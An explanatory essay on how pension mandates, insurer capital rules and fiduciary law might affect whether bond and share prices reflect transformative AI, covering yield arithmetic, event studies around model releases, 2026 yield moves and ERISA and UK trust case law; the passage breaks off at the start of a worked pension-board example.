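# Pension mandates, fiduciary rules and the pricing of transformative AI

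## Who invests pension money, and how could their rules affect a price?

Pension funds, insurers and state investment funds invest money for future retirees, policyholders and citizens, and they must follow rules. Supervisors check that a pension plan owns enough to pay what it has promised, and they require insurers to hold capital against possible losses. The law requires trustees to act loyally and prudently for members, which lawyers call fiduciary duty. Contracts limit how far fund managers can stray from an index. Because these institutions own a large part of the world's long-term bonds and shares, rules that steer their buying may move prices.

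Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists who study its effect on asset prices often model it as growth of 30% a year, or as human extinction. The prospect of either would change what a bond or a share is worth today. If market prices show little sign of it, one possible reason is that the biggest investors work under rules that don't let them account for such scenarios. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing who these investors are, what rules bind them and who trades against them.

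### From a payslip to the market

A teacher in a US state might pay $300 a month into the state's pension plan. The state legislature sets the contribution and the pension formula, and a board of trustees receives the money. The board has a fiduciary duty and makes the main investment decision, how to split the money between shares, bonds, property and other assets. Few trustees are investment professionals, so the board usually hires a consulting firm to forecast the return and risk of each type of asset, propose a split and draw up a shortlist of managers. Consultants set no rules, but a board that works from a consultant's forecasts will rarely discuss an outcome that the forecasts omit.

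The board then divides most of the money among asset managers. Each manager signs a contract that names a benchmark, the index against which the board will judge the return. The contract often also caps tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's. An index company decides which shares or bonds the benchmark contains. By the time somebody places an order, several other parties have narrowed the choice.

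A growing share of the money is in index funds, which copy a benchmark, so the person who places the order makes no judgement about price. Index funds managed $26.7 trillion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship*. Other investment funds were 3.6 times as large as index funds in 2015 and 1.4 times as large in 2024.

John (2026), in *Public pensions have $578 billion riding on AI stocks*, reported an estimate by the Equable Institute, a pension research group, that US state and local plans have 9% to 11% of their $6.42 trillion in AI-related companies. The institute's director, Anthony Randazzo, said that many trustees do not know their plan's full exposure. Those trustees can hardly have chosen the level of exposure, which came from indexes and managers' picks.

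Suppose the teacher's neighbour works for a firm with a defined-contribution plan, in which the pension depends on what the invested money earns. The employer or the plan provider offers a menu of funds and names a default for members who choose nothing. Regulators can change many portfolios by changing that default. Croatia made its default funds less conservative in 2019, and New Zealand did the same in 2021, according to the OECD's *Pension Markets in Focus 2025* (2025).

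### How much each type of institution owns

The teacher has a defined-benefit plan, which promises a set pension and must fund it. The plan's liabilities are the present value of those promises, and supervisors watch its funding ratio, which is its assets divided by its liabilities. If the investments fall short, the employer or the taxpayer has to make up the gap. In the neighbour's plan the member takes the loss, so there are no liabilities to match and no funding ratio to maintain.

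Pension plans in OECD countries held $63.1 trillion at the end of 2024, and public reserve funds, which back state pensions, held another $6.7 trillion, according to the OECD's *Pension assets grew to a record level in 2024*. The trade publication IPE reported a preliminary OECD figure for the end of 2025 of $70.3 trillion, which appears to cover only the plans. Most of this money is American. US retirement assets, including individual accounts, reached $51.2 trillion in June 2026, a third of US household financial assets, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US Retirement Assets Soar to $51.2 Trillion* (2026).

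Defined-benefit plans' share of pension assets fell from 39.7% in 2014 to 31.9% in 2024, by the OECD's count. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study 2026* (2026) put the defined-contribution share in the seven largest markets at 63% at the end of 2025, and reported that 48% of assets across both types of plan were in shares and 31% in bonds. In the US, most defined-benefit money is in government plans, which held $10.0 trillion at the end of 2025, compared with $3.1 trillion in private-sector plans, according to PLANSPONSOR's *US Retirement Assets Reached $49.1T in 2025*.

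Like defined-benefit plans, life insurers promise payments decades ahead, and they increasingly take those plans over. US employers paid insurers $48.1 billion in 2024 to assume their pension promises outright. Regulators require insurers to hold capital against possible losses, and more of it for riskier assets. The Federal Reserve's *Insurance Companies and Pension Funds; Total Financial Assets, Level* (2026) puts the combined assets of US insurers and pension funds at $44.9 trillion at the end of 2025.

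Sovereign funds, which invest a state's own wealth, are harder to measure. OECD bond statistics count them among foreign holders and don't list them separately. Norway's fund, the best-known example, owns sizeable stakes in companies across some 70 foreign markets. Investment Executive reported that an older OECD study found governments controlled 14% of world stock-market value, but that figure includes direct state shareholdings and public pension funds. A typical sovereign fund doesn't owe individuals pensions, so no funding test applies to it.

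Institutional investors own 47% of the world's listed companies by value, according to the OECD. Asset managers alone hold 65% of listed shares in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom. These figures overlap with the pension totals because asset managers hold much of this stock for pension plans.

By contrast, pension funds appear to own only a small share of government bonds. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) covers $53 trillion of these bonds in the United States, the euro area and Japan, of which foreign investors hold 28% and domestic central banks 20%. Domestic pension funds own about 4% of government and corporate bonds combined, half their share in 2007. That figure leaves out the bonds pension funds buy abroad, but even double that share would be far from a majority. Private defined-benefit plans in the United States, the plans most often associated with long bonds,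 held $319 billion of Treasuries at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Private Defined Benefit Pension Funds; Treasury Securities; Asset, Market Value Levels* (2026). That is roughly 1% of US government bonds.

Pension funds carry more weight in some markets than in others. British defined-benefit schemes have long been an important source of demand for long-dated and inflation-linked government bonds. Economists look first for a sign of transformative AI in the real yield on inflation-linked bonds, which is their yearly return above inflation. So if pension rules distort any price, it may well be the one that matters most for this question.

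### How a scenario gets into a price

An asset is worth the payments its owner expects from it, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. For a bond with yield y that pays C₁ after one year, C₂ after two years and so on, the price is

P = C₁/(1+y) + C₂/(1+y)² + C₃/(1+y)³ + …

A higher y makes every denominator larger and the price lower, and the later the payment, the more often the division by (1+y) repeats. Three inflation-linked bonds that each make a single payment of $100 in today's money show the effect:

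| Payment due in | Price at a real yield of 2% | Price at 3% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $98.04 | $97.09 | −1.0% |
| 10 years | $82.03 | $74.41 | −9.3% |
| 30 years | $55.21 | $41.20 | −25.4% |

Duration measures this sensitivity as roughly the percentage by which a bond loses value when its yield rises by one percentage point. The 30-year bond has a duration of 29.4 (30 divided by 1.02). The true loss is a little smaller, because duration is exact only for tiny changes in yield. Liabilities have a duration too, because a pension due in 30 years is the same sort of payment, except that the fund owes it instead of receiving it.

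Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the real yield will jump to 6% tomorrow, perhaps because an AI boom is about to raise growth (most economic models link faster growth to higher real yields). At 6% the 30-year bond is worth $17.41. Its expected value is then 0.9 × $55.21 + 0.1 × $17.41 = $51.43, which corresponds to a yield of 2.24%. A one-in-ten chance of losing two-thirds of the bond's value therefore raises its yield by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Many ordinary causes can move a long yield by that much in a month, so a small effect on prices is weak evidence that investors have ignored the scenario.

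The effect on share prices is less clear, because an AI boom could raise both a company's future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Which change has the larger effect depends on the company.

The efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970, holds that prices already reflect the available information. Anyone who knew better could profit by trading, and their trades would push the price towards the right level. This works if well-informed investors who are free to trade control enough money, even if other investors are uninformed or restricted.

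### Being unable to act, and leaving no trace in the price

It is easy to slide from "pension funds cannot act on an AI scenario" to "the market price therefore leaves it out". The conclusion does not follow, and a toy market shows why. Suppose rules force some institutions to own a fixed number of the 30-year bonds whatever they cost. Investors free of the rules own the rest, and they want a discount for carrying the risk. The price is then

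P = V − a × (S − B)

where V is what free investors think the bond is worth, S the number of bonds in issue, B the number that the institutions must own, and a the discount that free investors want for each bond they carry. A larger B raises the price, so the rule does have an effect. But if free investors come to believe in the 10% scenario, V falls by $3.78 and the price falls by $3.78, whatever the size of B. The institutions have done nothing, and the scenario is in the price anyway. Free investors are the marginal investors here, the ones whose willingness to buy or sell a little more sets the price.

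A scenario is more easily left out of the price when institutions respond to price but omit the scenario from their forecasts. They see the cheaper bond as a bargain and buy it, which supports the price. If their capacity to carry bonds equals that of the free investors, the price falls by only half as much, $1.89. By this logic, a rule or habit that keeps a scenario out of forecasts can hide more of its effect on the price than a rule that dictates holdings.

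Real institutions fit neither case exactly. The OECD's debt report collects estimates of how much each type of investor changes its demand when the eight-year yield rises by one percentage point. Demand from pension funds and insurers falls by about 32% in the euro area and 17% in the Netherlands, while estimates for US pension funds range from about zero to a 24% increase. Where demand falls, these institutions are selling as bond prices drop, which would amplify the effect of AI news on yields. They probably sell because they hold bonds to hedge liabilities, whose value shrinks as yields rise. These estimates are uncertain, as the range for the United States shows, because price and demand move together and it is hard to tell cause from effect.

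Investors who are free of these rules do not fully offset their effect on prices. Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds that often trade with borrowed money, owned about 9% of US government bonds in 2025, up from 5% in 2022, and more than half of the government debt offices that the OECD surveyed described them as marginal buyers. Estimates show hedge funds selling German government bonds short (borrowing bonds in order to sell them) in 2016–2018 and again in 2022–2023, when central banks and other price-insensitive buyers had made the bonds expensive. The efficient-market hypothesis predicts this offsetting trade, but the bonds were still expensive while it went on. Most of these funds also trade on price gaps between similar securities, such as a bond and a matching derivative. A hedge fund can close every such gap without taking a view on whether real yields as a whole are too low, as trading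 on an AI scenario would require.

### Three tests for a rule

A rule binds if the institution would hold different assets without it. British defined-benefit plans had a funding ratio of 123.1% at the end of 2024, so a minimum of 100% would leave many of them room to change their investments. A board may also keep long bonds out of caution, in which case abolishing the rule would change little.

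A rule may keep AI exposure out of a pension portfolio, force it in or do neither. Funding tests favour long bonds, which lose most if an AI boom lifts real yields. Tracking an index that gives a large weight to chip makers instead pushes funds towards AI exposure.

Whether other investors can offset a rule's effect on a price depends on how much money is free of the rule, and on the costs and risks that stop informed investors from correcting a wrong price. Economists call these costs and risks limits to arbitrage.

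The Netherlands is a current example. Defined-benefit plans held 97.5% of Dutch pension assets at the end of 2023, and a law in force since July 2023 requires them to convert to defined contribution by 2028. The old promises pushed funds strongly towards very long bonds, and funds kept large interest-rate hedges ahead of the conversion. IPE reported that Dutch pension assets shrank by 2.8% in 2025, mainly through losses on bonds and hedges, while pension assets grew in most other countries. Holdings of government bonds longer than 20 years have fallen since 2020, before the law took effect, so ageing members and rising yields must explain part of the decline. Other investors have not fully offset the effect on prices. The OECD reports that the conversion is widely seen as one of the main reasons why long-term yields in the euro area rose relative to short-term ones in 2025. Someone looking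 for signs of transformative AI in long-term yields could easily mistake that rise for one.

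## Is transformative AI missing from asset prices?

The best-known argument that markets overlook transformative AI is based on people's reasons to save. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published it as an online post in 2023 and as an academic paper later that year. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today and may even want to borrow. People who expect humanity to be extinct in ten years have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates rise. Long-term real yields should therefore be high if investors take transformative AI seriously, but in 2022 they were low.

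### From growth to an interest rate

Economists usually express the link with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to see it. σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. (The 2023 post multiplies g by the inverse of this σ, which is equivalent.) With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. If people are less willing to shift consumption, say σ = 0.5, growth of 30% implies a rate of 61%. The historical data that Chow and colleagues collected include no real rate above 5%.

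Extinction risk raises ρ. A bond is worth nothing to its owner if nobody is alive when it pays, so if the chance of extinction is 1% a year, lenders will want about one extra percentage point of interest a year. But fear of a disaster that leaves survivors poor, such as a war or depression, lowers yields because people save more to prepare for it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) covers only the two extremes, 30% growth and extinction.

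They also compared the formula with historical data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries gave a similar result. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, and the 10- to 20-year periods overlap. None of these economies came near 30% growth, so the prediction for growth that fast depends much more on the theory than on the data.

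One objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the kind of economic growth matters, because the formula depends on how much people will value an extra dollar in future. If AI mainly makes existing goods cheaper, people will soon have plenty of them and an extra dollar will matter little. If it brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar could still be valuable in a rich world. People would then have a reason to save, and real rates might rise much less than the formula implies.

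### Real yields from 2022 to late 2026

The 30-year US real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over that year. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers who held it to maturity were certain to lose purchasing power. Chow and colleagues used the historical relationship between real yields and growth to make rough growth forecasts. The US 10-year real yield, also 1.6%, implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and Britain's −0.2% implied 0.7%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they estimated that the error in US government bonds alone was worth at least $1 trillion, though this does not establish whether investors could profit by betting on it.

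Yields have risen a lot since then. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.47% in February 2026 and 2.97% in August, the highest since October 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The 30-year real yield was about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*), and the 10-year real yield was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

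The 30-year real yield was probably about 3.0% in late November. The ordinary 30-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, was 5.295% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), and Enna estimated in August that the gap between the two yields was 2.26 percentage points.

A straight line through the two growth forecasts from 2022 pairs a 10-year real yield of 2.95% with growth of about 4% a year, though Chow and colleagues warned against taking this method too seriously. A decade of 4% growth would be exceptional for the United States, but it is far below 30%. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates. Most of the year's rise in yields came after that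 interview.

### How far would a one-in-five chance move a yield?

A rate of 31% applies only if investors are certain of 30% growth. Suppose instead that they assign probability p to that growth starting in year 10. The real rate stays at 2% unless the growth happens, in which case it rises to 31% for the last 20 years of a 30-year bond.

Take again the bond that pays $100, after inflation, in 30 years. If investors knew that no boom was coming, it would be worth $54.88 today. (The earlier table showed $55.21 because it compounds interest once a year, while this calculation compounds it continuously.) If they knew that the boom was coming, the bond would be worth 17 cents, because its owners would be so rich by then that $100 would hardly matter to them. The price is therefore very close to (1 − p) × $54.88, and the yield is higher than 2% by about

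−ln(1 − p)/30

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Chance of the boom | Price of the bond | Real yield | Rise in yield, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $54.88 | 2.00% | 0 |
| 10% | $49.41 | 2.35% | 0.35 |
| 20% | $43.94 | 2.74% | 0.74 |
| 26% | $40.66 | 3.00% | 1.00 |
| 50% | $27.52 | 4.30% | 2.30 |
| 75% | $13.84 | 6.59% | 4.59 |

A 20% chance that growth rises to 30% takes a fifth off the bond's price, but it adds only about 0.75 percentage points to the yield because the loss is spread over 30 years. The strength of the boom makes little difference. If growth rose to only 10%, a 20% chance would still add 0.61 points. The same formula applies to the risk of extinction before the bond pays, because the bond would then be worth nothing.

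A yield of 3% means that investors see a 26% chance of the boom if the real rate without AI is 2%, but no chance if that rate is 3%. Nobody knows the rate to within a percentage point, so we can't infer from the level of yields whether investors put the chance at zero or at one in four, though we can infer that they are not close to certain.

Comparing bonds of different maturities helps a little. In the example, the 10-year yield doesn't move because the boom begins only as that bond matures. Actual 10-year and 30-year real yields were equal at the end of 2022, and both were about 1.4 points higher by late 2026. For transformative AI to have raised both by the same amount, investors would have to think it about equally likely to arrive in any year, starting now. A 1.4-point rise would imply a 1.4% chance each year, or 13% over ten years and 34% over thirty. That would be the market's estimate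 if nothing else had affected yields since 2022, but many other things have.

### What yields did when new models came out

Another approach is to ask whether yields react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It tracks the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds from 30 trading days before each date to 30 after. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because share prices can move on news about a company's profits, while the price of a bond with fixed payments moves mainly when investors change how much they value future money.

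Yields fell on average, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and the fall lasted for the roughly six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi followed. It began a couple of weeks before the release, possibly because some outsiders had already seen the model. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation group METR a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before it came out.

Yields often move by a tenth of a point in a few weeks, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether their result could be due to chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured how yields changed around them. In a window of 15 trading days on either side, the change in 10-year Treasury yields was as extreme as the one around the actual release dates less than 1% of the time. They also kept the true dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days, to allow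 for the possibility that laboratories time their releases in response to one another. This test gave weaker results. With the 30-day window, and after a correction for the number of bonds tested, neither method gave a statistically significant result. There is therefore evidence of an effect, but it is sensitive to the choice of window.

Andrews and Farboodi judged whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI by using the forecasting website Metaculus, where people predict when a general AI system will arrive. The median predicted date moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of 13. Most of the fall in yields came around the 17. Around the other 13, yields did not rise, and the changes were smaller and not statistically significant. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news, because forecasts on other questions,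 such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, improved around them.

The fall in yields is puzzling, because under the Ramsey rule news that AI is advancing faster should raise them. In a simple version of the theory with σ at 0.5, each point of growth adds two points to the yield. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would then have lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. It is hard to see why a more capable model would make investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome less likely.

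The falls also can't all have been permanent unless something else pushed yields up by more. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by three points by the end of 2025, but the 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.47% in February 2026. So the study is good evidence that AI news reaches bond prices, and against the idea that the rules on big investors keep such news out entirely. It is much weaker evidence about how likely investors think transformative AI is.

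### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Several economists have tried to explain how yields could fall while investors expect faster growth. Caleb Maresca offers one explanation in a 2026 paper that Andrews and Farboodi discuss. If AI automates most work and the gains go to shareholders, people who live on wages and keep their savings in safe assets expect to be poorer, so they save more and buy more bonds. Yields then fall even though the economy is growing faster, because the people who set bond prices are not the ones getting rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarised a model of this kind in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

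In 2023, Chow and colleagues anticipated an objection about inequality. They answered that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so the newly rich would dominate, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. Their answer works if the rich trade freely in bonds and borrow against their future wealth, but not if they mostly hold risky assets and leave others to price safe bonds. In Maresca's earlier model, by contrast, households' wealth at the moment of invention determines how much automated labour they will control, and the expectation of transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% (*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, 2025). Because Maresca can get either sign by changing who receives the gains, anyone confident that yields must rise also has to be confident about how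 the gains will be distributed.

Ricardo Caballero proposed a related idea, also in 2026, in which AI's gains go to wealthy households that save a large share of their income. Their extra saving raises demand for safe assets and pushes yields down.

Kung, Lustig and Paron looked instead at the government's ability to repay. A government whose economy grows faster collects more tax and can repay its debts more easily. If good AI news makes US government debt safer, investors will accept a lower yield on it, for reasons that have little to do with how they value the future. One could test this by comparing government bonds with long bonds from very safe companies. If Kung and his colleagues are right, good AI news should lower government yields by more.

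Daniel Björkegren's comparison of open and closed AI models may offer a clue to which explanation is right. Companies that release open models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open ones. Maresca's account would fit this pattern if closed models concentrate the gains among a few companies' shareholders and open models spread them more widely. That is a guess about the cause, though, and there are few open releases to learn from. Andrews and Farboodi also found similar average results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models had open weights, to their list of companies.

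Andrews and Farboodi write that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The choice matters a lot for judging whether transformative AI is mispriced, because low yields are a sign that investors doubt it if the Ramsey rule is right, but are compatible with investors expecting it if Maresca's later model is right.

### What pushed yields up in 2026?

The nominal 30-year yield rose from 4.63% in late February 2026 to 5.66% in early October, according to Morningstar. Higher expected inflation could explain part of the rise, but *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in 10-year yields up to late September was in real yields. Expectations of transformative AI would affect real yields, but so would several other causes.

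Enna attributes the rise mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, together with heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* shows that real yields jumped after the war began and after the United States announced the "Liberation Day" tariffs in 2025. An inflation shock can raise real yields as well as expected inflation, because investors expect the central bank to raise interest rates in response.

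Government borrowing also affects long-term yields. In August, the Treasury sold 30-year bonds at 5.216%, the highest rate since 2001, which Fortune (2026) linked to investors' demand for more compensation to finance a growing deficit. Long-term yields are sensitive to the supply of bonds. The same month, 30-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points after the Treasury said it would double its purchases of its own long-term debt. By the formula above, a change of that size corresponds to a change of almost three percentage points in the chance of transformative AI.

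Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that inflation-adjusted borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest for more than a decade in August, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also links higher yields to technology companies' debt. In this explanation, AI raises yields even if no one in the bond market believes in transformative AI, because data centres need money now and lenders can charge more for it. The borrowers may believe more strongly in transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from technology companies' capital spending and industry forecasts that expected economic growth is high, though very uncertain.

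Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI and the larger part to inflation and deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They thought AI had raised yields mostly through higher growth expectations and less through borrowing. If that fifth applies to the whole rise from February to October, AI added about 0.2 points, which in the formula corresponds to a 6% chance of a boom that starts in year 10. The strategists may well have had a much milder speed-up in mind, and dividing up the rise this way involves a lot of judgement.

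According to Andrews and Farboodi's paper, if investors come to think extinction or limitless abundance more likely, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity lose value in the same proportion. The gap between their yields, which is roughly the inflation rate the market expects, therefore stays the same. Enna found that the 30-year gap stayed between about 2.2 and 2.3 percentage points for two years while real yields climbed. Both a growing fear of extinction and deficits would produce this pattern, so checking the gap can rule out the AI explanation but can't confirm it.

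The heavy selling of AI shares in November 2026 was a rough test of whether expected AI growth or AI borrowing had pushed real yields up. If so, fear of an AI slowdown should have brought them down. The ordinary 30-year yield did fall for six trading days in a row, up to 23 November, but by then it was only 0.014 points lower than at the end of October. Inflation-linked bonds did worse, so real yields rose. According to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a Chinese report on the sell-off, a global index of inflation-linked bonds lost 1.91% in the month, against 0.43% for ordinary government bonds, the widest gap since December 2022.

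The Chinese report attributes these moves to cheaper oil, worry that investment would slow and central banks' greater willingness to tighten. The US 10-year inflation gap shrank from 2.36 to 2.15 points, which a change in the chance of extinction cannot explain. Fear of slower growth alone should have lowered real yields, so the central banks probably mattered more. The two-year US yield, which closely follows expectations of the central bank's rate, rose from 4.69% to 4.86% in one week around the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

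In November AI shares fell while real yields rose, the opposite of what one would expect if optimism about AI had been the main cause of the year's rise in yields. The pattern seems to fit better with Andrews and Farboodi's result that good AI news lowers yields. One month in which oil prices also fell and central banks' mood changed is weak evidence for either view, but it makes it harder to attribute most of the 2026 rise in yields to expectations of AI growth.

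### Why share prices are an ambiguous signal

It may seem odd to search for AI in government bonds when AI companies' shares have risen so much. The trouble is that faster growth raises discount rates as well as profits. A common formula values a share at next year's dividend divided by (r − g), if dividends grow at the rate g for ever. Putting the Ramsey rule in place of r gives

price ÷ dividend = 1 / (ρ + g × (1/σ − 1))

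If σ is 1, the two effects cancel and growth drops out of the formula. With ρ at 1%, the share then costs 100 times its dividend whether the economy grows by 2% or 30%. If σ is 0.5, raising growth from 2% to 30% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to about three. If σ is greater than 1, faster growth raises the price. Economists disagree about the value of σ. Chow and colleagues add that the prospect of extinction would lower share prices, so even if investors expected both faster growth and a risk of extinction, the effects on prices could cancel out.

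These calculations cover the whole stock market. An individual AI company's share price can rise because investors expect it to take profits from other companies, even if they don't expect the economy to grow faster. A high share price for a chip maker is therefore compatible with ordinary expectations for the rest of the economy.

Fear of AI can also raise share prices. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Chen on why progress in AI might have this effect when investors want protection and can't buy it directly. An accountant who thinks AI may take her job, for example, can't buy insurance against that. Shares in AI companies would probably do well if it happened, so she buys some and accepts a high price. If enough people do this, AI shares become expensive partly because investors fear the outcome, and the price overstates the profits they expect. It would then be a mistake to read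 the price as a forecast of AI growth.

AI share prices also depend on who investors expect to earn money from the technology. In January 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. Cheaper training, if anything, brings transformative AI closer, but Nvidia's shares fell because investors thought developers would need fewer chips. By the end of June the price had passed its earlier record as spending on AI continued to grow. Investors were revising their estimates of who would earn money, so the fall and the recovery are little evidence of a change in their views on transformative AI.

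### How large a gap is left?

In 2022, the case for mispricing was fairly strong, at least for anyone who trusted the Ramsey rule and expected transformative AI within a few decades. As of late 2026, the strength of the case depends on how likely one thinks transformative AI is and how much of the rise in yields one attributes to it.

Someone who gives the boom in year 10 a 20% chance and thinks the real rate without AI is 2% would expect a 30-year real yield of about 2.7%. The actual yield is about 3.0%. If AI accounts for everything above 2%, nothing is missing from the price. If AI accounts for only 0.2 points, in line with ING's estimate, about half a point is missing. Someone who gives the boom a 50% chance would expect a yield of 4.3%, so the gap is 1.3 to 2.1 points under the same two assumptions. At a 75% chance, the gap is 3.6 to 4.4 points.

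These figures all assume that good news about AI should raise yields. If Maresca's 2026 model is closer to the truth, there may be no gap to explain, whatever probability one gives transformative AI. Pension funds' purchases of long bonds may also be holding yields down, in which case the market-implied probability of transformative AI is higher than these figures indicate. On present evidence, the yield gap left for pension and insurance rules to explain is at most half a percentage point if one gives transformative AI a 20% chance, and about two points if one gives it a 50% chance.

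## Does fiduciary law stop trustees from acting on a transformative-AI scenario?

No American or British law forbids a pension board from considering transformative AI or changing its portfolio because of it. The law governs whose interests the board must serve and how carefully it must decide. A board that acts on an unusual forecast may still have to defend its reasoning in court, and that prospect could deter trustees even if they would win.

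### What trustees owe their members

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers the plans of private employers in the United States. It applies to about 837,000 retirement plans with more than $12 trillion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026). Section 404 imposes a duty of loyalty, which requires the people who run a plan to act solely in the interest of members and their beneficiaries, for the exclusive purpose of paying benefits and reasonable expenses. It also imposes a duty of prudence, which requires the care and skill that a prudent person familiar with such matters would use in a similar enterprise with similar aims. Trustees must also diversify to minimise the risk of large losses, unless it is clearly prudent not to. Anyone who breaches these duties is personally liable to the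 plan.

Section 404 refers to the circumstances "then prevailing", so a court considers what trustees could have known when they decided. Under a Labor Department regulation dating from 1979, trustees should also consider how an investment affects the whole portfolio. Shares that would be reckless as a plan's only holding may be prudent as 3% of its assets.

Congress left state and local government plans out of ERISA, so a state teachers' plan follows state law, though many states borrowed ERISA's wording. California's constitution also puts a board's duty to its members above any other duty. Some state legislatures have ordered their own plans to sell particular assets.

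British trustees' duties come largely from court decisions, of which *Cowan v Scargill* (1985) is the best known. The miners' union appointed half the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme. These trustees, led by the union's president, Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its overseas investments, gradually sold the ones it had and kept out of energy businesses that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled that trustees must put their own politics aside and act in the best interests of present and future members, which normally means their best financial interests.

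Megarry also held that trustees need not follow the investment advice they take, but can't reject it merely because they sincerely disagree. To reject it, they must also be acting as an ordinary prudent person would. So being sure that transformative AI is near would not, by itself, entitle a trustee to overrule an adviser who thinks it is nonsense.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in a 2014 report on the duties of investment intermediaries that trustees should take account of any financially material factor, and should decide for themselves, after taking advice, which factors are material. They may act on other concerns, such as ethical objections to an industry, only if they have good reason to think that members share the concern and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. Transformative AI would change the value of almost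 everything a pension fund owns, so it counts as a financial factor. The trustees decide whether it is likely enough to act on.

### How courts judge an investment decision

Courts in both countries mostly examine how trustees reached a decision. In *Meiners v Wells Fargo* (2018), a member complained that his plan's funds had done worse than a rival fund. The appeals court held that the success of one fund with a different strategy did not show that the plan's choice was imprudent "at the outset". In *Hughes v Northwestern University* (2022), the US Supreme Court told judges to respect the range of reasonable judgements a fiduciary may make.

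Good intentions do not excuse a trustee's poor work. In *Donovan v Cunningham* (1983), an appeals court wrote that "a pure heart and an empty head are not enough". Government bonds are not automatically prudent either. In *GIW Industries v Trevor, Stewart, Burton & Jacobsen* (1990), another appeals court held an investment manager liable for putting most of a plan's money into 30-year US government bonds without properly investigating when the plan would need cash.

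Trustees who miss a boom face little legal risk, even if their process was bad. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), the English Court of Appeal considered a bank that had managed a family trust for decades while misunderstanding its powers to buy shares. The heir received about £269,000 and argued that a competent trustee would have left her more than £1 million. The judges criticised the bank but dismissed her claim because she could not prove that a prudent trustee would have done better.

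In *Fifth Third Bancorp v Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a fiduciary may generally rely on the market price of a publicly traded share as the best available estimate of its value. A claim that trustees should have known from public information that the price was wrong will therefore usually fail. Almost everything known about AI progress is public, so this application of the efficient-market hypothesis gives a strong defence to trustees who leave the pricing of transformative AI to the market.

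### A board that sees a 15% chance

Suppose a defined-benefit plan owes inflation-linked pensions worth $1,000 million and has $1,100 million of assets, a funding ratio of 110%. To keep the sums simple, all the pensions fall due in 15 years. After taking advice, the trustees put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 15%.

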